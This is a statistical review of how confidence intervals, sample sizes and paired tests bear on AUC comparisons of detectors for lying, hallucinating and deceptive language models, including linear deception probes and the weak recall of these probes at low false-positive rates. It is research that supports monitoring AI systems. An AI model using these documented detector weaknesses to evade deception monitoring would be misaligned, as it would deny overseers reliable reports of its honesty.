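Planning for the strictest of these thresholds raises the requirement from 220 shared cases per class to about 470. If the team only wants to compare nine new detectors with the one it already uses, it makes nine comparisons and needs about 370 cases per class. It should choose these comparisons before it sees the results. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports uncorrected intervals for AUC gaps across several models and datasets and calls them exploratory, which is a weaker but honest approach.

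*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a free Python library that includes many of these methods, with paired tests, cluster resampling, power calculations and Holm's correction. As a demonstration, Chandrahas reanalysed the published accuracies of nine language models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were significant on their own (p between about 0.02 and 0.03) but not after correction for all 36 comparisons. The models' answers to individual questions were not public, so the analysis had to treat the samples as separate. A paired test might have found more real differences.

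The library works with one score per item, such as right or wrong, so it can compare how many lies two detectors catch at fixed thresholds. A team comparing AUCs still needs DeLong's test or its own bootstrap.

### Intervals that are too narrow

Miller's standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent items is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation fails for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each size, they drew 100 true accuracies between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets from each, and measured how often the intervals contained the true accuracy.

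With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. The Wilson interval, which calculates the standard error separately for each possible true accuracy, had coverage close to 95%, as did a Bayesian interval that initially treats all accuracies as equally likely. With clustered questions, intervals using Miller's correction were still too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. In paired comparisons of two models, all the non-Bayesian methods did badly with few questions.

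The simulations favour the Bayesian methods somewhat, because the true accuracies came from the distributions that those methods assume. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulations with other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the standard ones. They accept that the standard methods work when there are thousands of questions.

They did not test AUCs, but DeLong's intervals had the same weakness in the small samples described earlier. A comparison with 220 independent cases per class should avoid most of it. When answers share prompts, the number of prompts determines whether the approximation works, so 220 answers from 15 prompts are not enough.

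### Recall at a low false positive rate

A detector that screens 100,000 honest answers a day would raise 10,000 false alarms at a false positive rate of 10% and 1,000 at a rate of 1%. Few teams could review even 1,000 a day. Such a detector therefore needs high sensitivity (also called recall) at a very low false positive rate, but most of the area under the ROC curve lies at higher rates. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) acknowledges that lie detectors in use need strict limits on false positives, but it reports AUCs because it studies how models represent lies. McNeil and Hanley (1984) showed how to put confidence limits on sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate, including for several curves from the same patients.

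Showing that a detector has a low false positive rate takes many negatives, which here are honest answers. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 300 honest answers is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so a detector that raises none may still have a rate of about 1%. For that result, the two-sided exact and Wilson intervals that Bowyer and colleagues describe have upper limits of 1.2% and 1.3%, while the standard interval runs from 0 to 0. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% in the same way takes 3,000 honest answers with no false alarms.

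A team also has to estimate the threshold from a sample. To aim for a 1% false positive rate, it might use the third-highest score among 300 honest answers, but the true rate on new answers could be well above or below 1%.

| Honest answers used to set a 1% threshold | 95% range of the true false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0.2% to 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.7% to 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

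This uncertainty can reverse a comparison. If scores are normal with equal spreads, a detector with an AUC of 0.85 catches about 19% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%, and one with an AUC of 0.80 catches about 13%. At a false positive rate of 2%, the weaker detector also catches about 19%. A threshold set on 300 honest answers to give a 1% rate could by chance give 2%, which would be enough to hide the whole difference.

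Suppose first that both thresholds give a false positive rate of exactly 1%. The right test is McNemar's, which uses only the deceptive answers that one detector catches and the other misses. If the two detectors' scores correlate at 0.65 in each class, as in the AUC example, the test needs about 300 deceptive answers for 80% power. In a typical result, 36 of those would be caught only by the stronger detector and 16 only by the weaker one, which gives p ≈ 0.008.

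Allowing for the uncertainty in the thresholds raises the requirement to about 2,600 deceptive and 2,600 honest answers, compared with 220 of each for the AUCs. If deceptive answers are scarce, 380 of them with 10,000 honest ones would give the same power. Testing both detectors on the same honest answers helps little here, because of the 1% that one detector flags, the other flags only about a fifth. *DESIGNROC* provides a program that calculates sample sizes for this measure and the full AUC, with either separate or shared cases.

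### A design for two deception detectors

Suppose a team uses detector Y, a language model that rates answers for honesty, and expects its AUC to be about 0.80. The team is considering detector X, which reads the tested model's internal activity, and would switch if X's AUC were 0.05 higher.

1. Freeze both detectors before collecting any test answers. Y's ratings vary between runs, so the team uses the average of five ratings, as it does in practice.

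2. Choose the main comparison, which is the AUC gap on shared answers, tested at the two-sided 5% level with 80% power for a gap of 0.05.

3. Assume a cautious correlation. The detectors work differently, so the team plans for AUCs that correlate at 0.5 instead of 0.6. This requires 274 independent answers per class.

4. Allow for clusters. The team will write three versions of each prompt and expects ρ to be 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.3, or 1.6, which raises the number to 439 per class.

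5. Allow for discarded answers. If graders disagree about 5% of them, the team needs 462 per class. That takes 154 prompts in three versions, each answered once honestly and once deceptively, or 924 answers in all.

6. Have two people label every answer without seeing the detectors' scores. The team reports how many answers it discarded, since these may be the hardest cases and leaving them out could raise both AUCs.

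7. Calculate the gap and its interval by resampling the 154 prompts 10,000 times. The 95% interval should extend about 0.035 on either side of the observed gap.

8. Apply a rule fixed in advance. A gap of 0.06 would have an interval of about 0.025 to 0.095, so X would be better, though perhaps by less than 0.05. A gap of 0.01, with an interval of −0.025 to 0.045, would rule out the improvement the team wanted. A gap of 0.03 would leave both questions open, because its interval would run from −0.005 to 0.065.

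9. Collect another 10,000 honest answers to different prompts, and set each detector's threshold at its 100th-highest score among them. The team then compares how many of the deceptive answers each detector catches. If the true recalls are 19% and 13%, this comparison has only about a 64% chance of reaching significance, so it is secondary. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 250 prompts instead of 154.

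## How strong is the evidence in published safety evaluations that report AUCs?

In five evaluations of AI systems from 2026, the smaller class ranges from two cases to more than 900. The largest test shows beyond reasonable doubt that one system ranks answers better than another, while the smallest is too small to rank its systems. Some of the AUCs also depend heavily on how a team labelled its cases or which datasets it pooled.

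### Hallucination detectors tested on five correct answers

*Does the Ranking Hold?* tested four hallucination detectors on two language models small enough to run on a laptop, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. Each model answered 200 trivia questions from memory. Wrong answers counted as positives and correct answers as negatives. Llama got 12 questions right and Qwen got 5.

The token margin detector uses the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. The other three detectors draw five more answers to the same question and check whether they agree with one another or with the first answer. A simple lexical baseline measures shared wording, semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, and SelfCheckGPT counts contradictions. The last column of the table recomputes each interval on the logit scale, using Newcombe's variance formula and the class sizes.

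| Model | Detector | AUC | Published 95% interval | Logit 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (12 correct) | Lexical baseline | 0.84 | 0.75 to 0.91 | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| Llama | SelfCheckGPT | 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.88 | 0.56 to 0.85 |
| Llama | Token margin | 0.72 | 0.57 to 0.84 | 0.55 to 0.84 |
| Llama | Semantic entropy | 0.69 | 0.50 to 0.86 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| Qwen (5 correct) | Semantic entropy | 0.89 | 0.80 to 0.96 | 0.64 to 0.97 |
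| Qwen | Token margin | 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.95 | 0.64 to 0.97 |
| Qwen | Lexical baseline | 0.87 | 0.77 to 0.97 | 0.62 to 0.97 |
| Qwen | SelfCheckGPT | 0.86 | 0.72 to 0.96 | 0.60 to 0.96 |

The published intervals come from a bootstrap. For Qwen they are much too narrow, because every resample draws on the same five correct answers.

The paper's main finding is that the ranking of the detectors "actively inverts" between the two models, with a rank correlation of −0.80. But Qwen's four AUCs lie within 0.04 of one another, and each has a standard error of about 0.08, so their order is largely chance. Of the 24 ways to order four detectors, 4 would give a correlation of −0.80 or lower, so two unrelated rankings would look this inverted one time in six. The paper also concludes that rankings published for larger models do not carry over to small ones, but it compares the two small models only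 with each other.

Its other finding is that the lexical baseline is statistically indistinguishable from the more elaborate detectors. On Llama, the baseline's AUC is 0.145 higher than that of semantic entropy. A test of this difference gives p ≈ 0.14 if the two AUCs are independent, but p ≈ 0.02 if they correlate at 0.6, which is plausible because both methods use the same extra answers. The authors released the score of every answer, so anyone can settle this with a paired test.

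### A criterion fixed in advance

Before running the study, the authors predicted that the lexical baseline's AUC would fall inside the 95% interval of semantic entropy or SelfCheckGPT on at least half of the models. With two models, one success was enough, and the baseline succeeded on both. (The paper's own check is whether the intervals overlap, which is easier to pass, but the AUCs meet the stricter rule too.)

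Fixing a criterion in advance stops a team from choosing one that suits its results, but the criterion can still be a poor one. This criterion is an inclusion rule, which gets easier to pass as samples shrink. Suppose the baseline's true AUC were 0.70 and the other detectors' were 0.85. With 12 correct answers on one model and 5 on the other, the baseline would pass about 70% of the time, even if only one of the two rival detectors counted. With 200 correct and 200 wrong answers per model, it would almost never pass. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the baseline is as good as its rivals, although failing would have been good evidence that it differs from them.

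A user who wants to save computing time needs to know whether the baseline is at most slightly worse than the other method. This calls for a non-inferiority test, the one-sided version of an equivalence test. With a margin of 0.05, the baseline passes if the 90% interval for its AUC minus the other method's lies entirely above −0.05. The interval against semantic entropy on Llama runs from −0.02 to 0.31 even if the two AUCs are independent, so the baseline passes and the data support a stronger claim than "indistinguishable". The interval on Qwen, with a correlation of 0.6, runs from about −0.13 to 0.10, so the test is inconclusive and the data support almost no claim.

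The same paper also tested the detectors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and found AUCs of only 0.46 to 0.59. An automatic grader marked about 60% of the answers correct, so both classes are large and the intervals extend only about 0.08 on either side of each AUC. This near-chance result is therefore better supported than any of the trivia results.

The authors call the result a labelling failure rather than a detector failure. Models of this size usually get less than 30% of TruthfulQA right, so the grader must have passed many wrong answers. The arithmetic supports only part of this explanation. If 30% of the answers were right and the grader passed all of them, half of the answers it marked correct would be wrong. If those mistakes were unrelated to the detectors' scores, a true AUC of 0.80 would fall only to 0.65, but the eight AUCs average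 0.53.

Another explanation is that a model that has learned a misconception may repeat it confidently every time, so neither its confidence nor the agreement between its answers will reveal the mistake. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* offers evidence for this. It used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA with an answer key, which ruled out grading errors, and a standard measure of the models' confidence still had AUCs of only 0.56 to 0.61.

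### Intervals on the difference itself

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* mainly examines whether a model can check its own work. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then rereads the question and its answer and judges whether the answer is correct. The probability it gives to "True" is its self-verification score. The main baseline is a confidence score that needs no second reading and is calculated from the average log-probability of the words in each option.

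Because both scores rate the same answers, the study resampled the questions 2,000 times, recalculated the gap between the two AUCs each time, and reported a 95% interval for the gap. The table gives four of its results for the default prompt. Two of these are for the same model on ARC-Challenge (a set of difficult science questions) or TruthfulQA.

| Model and questions | Baseline AUC | Self-verification AUC | 95% interval for the gap |
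|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.29 to 0.37 |
| Qwen-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Phi-2, TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.61 | −0.04 to 0.07 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.56 | 0.36 | −0.27 to −0.13 |

Self-verification clearly helps a great deal in the first row and clearly does harm in the last. In the third, it could be slightly better or slightly worse. Separate intervals around the two AUCs would not have shown this.

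The study made 20 such comparisons, across five models, two question sets and two prompts, and 13 of the uncorrected intervals exclude zero. After Holm's correction, with p-values estimated from the widths of the intervals, about ten gaps remain significant. Both results for Qwen-7B on TruthfulQA, the only ones on that question set that the paper calls clearly positive, are no longer significant. If the correction covered only the ten comparisons with the default prompt, the Qwen-7B result with that prompt would narrowly remain significant, so the evidence for it is modest.

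The choice of baseline affects the conclusion more than the correction does. When the baseline uses the total log-probability of each option instead of the average, its AUC for Qwen-7B on TruthfulQA is 0.74, well above the 0.67 for self-verification. The paper gives no confidence interval for that gap. The total and the average can favour different options, so the two scores may rate different answers. DeLong's paired test would therefore not apply, but resampling whole questions would still work.

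### A gap that every criterion confirms

In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read a question and another model's answer and estimate the probability that the answer is correct. They trained it on 32,419 answers from seven language models to questions from 20 benchmarks. On 1,953 test answers, about half of them correct, Pinocchio had an AUC of 0.863 (interval 0.847 to 0.879). The best simpler method they ran on the whole test set combined the answering model's stated confidence with the length of its answer, and had an AUC of 0.649 (0.624 to 0.673).

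The choice of criterion makes no difference here. The intervals are far apart, and neither contains the other AUC. The gap of 0.214 is about 14 times its standard error even if the two AUCs are treated as independent, and its 95% interval is roughly 0.185 to 0.243. DeLong's paired test gives p < 0.001, but it treats answers by several models to the same question as independent cases. Even if seven answers to a question carried only as much information as one, the gap would still be more than five standard errors.

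The cause of the gap is less clear. Pinocchio's input includes the name of the benchmark, and the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, from 17% of answers correct to 88%. Its AUC pools all of them, so about 96% of the pairs it compares consist of a correct answer from one benchmark and a wrong answer from another. Based on the published counts, a predictor that used only the average accuracy on each benchmark would have an AUC of about 0.75, compared with 0.649 for the best simpler method. The 0.75 is slightly too high, because the accuracies come from the test answers themselves. A good part of Pinocchio's lead could therefore come from information that the simpler methods never received. Without the names of the benchmark and the answering model, its AUC falls to 0.813.

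Hayes and colleagues checked whether Pinocchio uses the answers. They took 397 questions that some models had answered correctly and others had not, and calculated the AUC within each question. Pinocchio averaged 0.726, whereas a predictor that ignored the answer would score 0.5. Within single benchmarks, its AUC averaged 0.793. Which figure is relevant depends on the use. A company whose questions vary as much in difficulty as these 20 benchmarks might expect about 0.86, but someone choosing between several answers to one question should expect about 0.73.

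Pooling has the same effect in a second comparison, between Pinocchio and methods that draw ten answers from the model and measure their agreement. On 700 questions from seven benchmarks, all answered by LLaMA-3.1-8B, Pinocchio had an AUC of 0.81 and the best sampling method had 0.57. A predictor that used only LLaMA's accuracy on each benchmark would also have scored 0.81. When the AUCs are calculated within each benchmark and then averaged, Pinocchio's lead shrinks from 0.24 to 0.12 (0.75 against 0.63).

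Some single-benchmark results contain almost no information. LLaMA answered only 2 of 100 questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. One sampling method had an AUC of 0.827 and Pinocchio had 0.791. The paper treats these results as consistent with sampling working when answers are short. With two correct answers, the logit interval for 0.827 runs from about 0.38 to 0.97.

### Deception or error?

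*Confidently Deceptive* requires at least ten responses per class, which would have excluded that SimpleQA result and Qwen's results on the trivia questions, but not Llama's.

The paper's main results are far above that minimum. Language models answered questions in scenarios that pressured them to mislead someone, then rated how likely their answers were to be true. The study used a low rating as a sign of deception. Another language model, GPT-5-Nano, read each response and its reasoning and decided whether the response was deceptive, without seeing the ratings.

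On DeceptionBench, with prompts that did not ask for falsehoods, the ratings had an AUC of 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.72 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Each prompt condition supplied at least about 120 responses in each class for both models. At that size, the logit intervals are roughly 0.84 to 0.92 and 0.65 to 0.77. Qwen also rated how firmly it could defend each answer, and that rating had an AUC of 0.73. The gap of 0.15 is about four standard errors even without allowing for the shared responses, so the first rating is clearly the better signal for Qwen on this benchmark.

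The paper's highest AUC, 0.99, comes from pooling these responses with others whose prompts told the model to give a false answer. The authors acknowledge that this AUC may partly reflect differences between the prompts. A signal that only detected an instruction to lie would do well on the pooled responses, so the problem resembles the effect of pooling benchmarks.

A harder problem is that the labels may partly reflect whether a response is correct, not just whether it is deceptive. GPT-5-Nano was instructed to label a response honest if it matched the benchmark's reference answer, unless it contained a separate attempt to mislead. Many of the honest responses are therefore likely to be right, and many of the deceptive ones wrong. A model that is good at recognising its own mistakes could get a high AUC even if its ratings didn't distinguish lies from honest errors. Calculating the AUC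 among wrong answers only would show whether the ratings make that distinction.

### Two AUCs on the same role-play data

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained five linear probes for deception on Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe scores a text by measuring the model's internal activity along one direction. The training data were 306 true statements, each cut off before its end and shown once with a prompt describing the assistant as honest and once with a prompt describing it as deceptive.

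They then tested the probes on two datasets unlike the training data. AI Liar has 27 honest-deceptive pairs in which the assistant's answer is identical and only the background in the prompt makes it a lie. AUCs there ranged from 0.82 to 0.99. Roleplaying has 371 pairs in which a character with a reason to lie gives either an honest or a deceptive answer, and AUCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.71. The paper also pools the two datasets, which gives AUCs of 0.57 to 0.72. Roleplaying supplies 87% of the honest-deceptive comparisons in that pool and AI Liar less than 1%, so readers can learn almost nothing about AI Liar from the pooled AUCs.

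Some intervals look too narrow because the dataset is small. The best probe on AI Liar had an AUC of 0.992, with a published bootstrap interval of 0.97 to 1.00. Newcombe's method gives 0.91 to 1.00, which may be too wide because the method ignores the pairing of the answers. Sampling error still cannot explain the difference between the datasets, because the best AUC on Roleplaying was 0.706, with an interval of 0.67 to 0.74. In AI Liar, as in the training data, only the prompt changes, which is not the case in Roleplaying.

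Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, who created the Roleplaying data, had reported a much higher AUC on it in 2025, which Bajwa and Poesio give as 0.964. The difference of 0.258 is more than ten standard errors, so the two AUCs disagree by any reasonable criterion.

Yet this is not a failed replication of the 2025 result, because Bajwa and Poesio trained new probes on a smaller model. Apollo's probe read the activity of Llama-3.3-70B, which is almost nine times as large. Each AUC may be accurate for its own probes. But the lower one counts against the broader claim that this way of building probes produces good deception detectors for any language model.

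Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most plausible reason for the gap, but the evidence they cite is mixed. McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of probe on models of three sizes to recognise high-stakes conversations, and its AUC rose only from 0.887 with 8 billion parameters to 0.916 with 70 billion. Bajwa and Poesio's own high-stakes probe of that kind scored 0.755 on a dataset where McKenzie and colleagues' 70B probe had reached about 0.96. If size accounts for only about 0.03 of that 0.2 difference, most of it must have another cause. Detecting deception may depend more on size, but we can't tell from these numbers.

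The choice of layer is one possible explanation. Bajwa and Poesio picked the layer with the best AUC on the training data, but ten neighbouring layers all scored at least 0.996, so the training data gave almost no reason to prefer one of them. These layers may perform quite differently on Roleplaying. Running the same procedure on the 70B model, which Bajwa and Poesio suggest as future work, would show how much model size matters.

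With a threshold that allows false alarms on 1% of honest answers, the best 8B probe caught 29 of the 371 deceptive role-play answers, a recall of 8%, and the other four caught 1% to 5%. If scores were normal with equal spreads, an AUC of 0.964 would correspond to a recall of about 59%. The 8% is uncertain because the threshold allows false alarms on fewer than four of the 371 honest answers.

The AUC is also a poor guide to which probe has the best recall. In the same paper, two probes for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) had AUCs of 0.88 and 0.86 on arithmetic questions. At a 1% false positive rate, the first detected 20% of the sycophantic answers and the second detected 5%.

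Bajwa and Poesio also conclude that logistic regression detects deception better than a simpler method, which takes the difference between the average activity in the two classes. On Roleplaying, the best logistic regression probe had an AUC of 0.706, and the best probe using the simpler method had 0.669. The paper gives no interval for this gap. The p-value would be about 0.18 if the AUCs were independent and 0.03 if they correlated at 0.6, so the published figures are not enough to determine whether logistic regression is better.

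### Direct replications

None of these five papers tests another team's finished detector on new cases from the source that team first tested it on. Bajwa and Poesio rebuilt a published method on a different model, and *Does the Ranking Hold?* applied published methods to new models.

Two of the papers test semantic entropy on the same set of trivia questions, TriviaQA. Hayes and colleagues report an AUC of 0.74 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The logit intervals for the two smaller models in *Does the Ranking Hold?* both contain that value, but they are so wide that this hardly confirms it.

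Hayes and colleagues came closest to repeated validation when they tested Pinocchio on answers from 13 language models that were absent from its training data. The AUCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.022. That standard deviation includes sampling error, so Pinocchio's true AUC seems to vary much less between these models than the AUCs of cardiovascular risk models vary between settings, where τ averaged 0.055. But one team ran all 13 tests on the same family of benchmarks, so the result does not show how well Pinocchio would do on new kinds of questions.

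Deception detectors may be less stable. The best probe on Roleplaying had an AUC of 0.97 on AI Liar, 0.27 higher than on Roleplaying, even though the language model was the same. *Confidently Deceptive* also cites 2026 work by Cooney and colleagues, who found that detectors based on internal activity or word probabilities did substantially worse when moved from models prompted to lie to models trained to lie.

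To replicate Apollo's AUC of 0.964 directly, researchers would run the unchanged 70B probe on newly written role-play scenarios of the same kind. If the original figure is based on about 371 cases per class, a second set of that size would have an 80% chance of showing agreement within 0.03, provided the true AUC has not changed.
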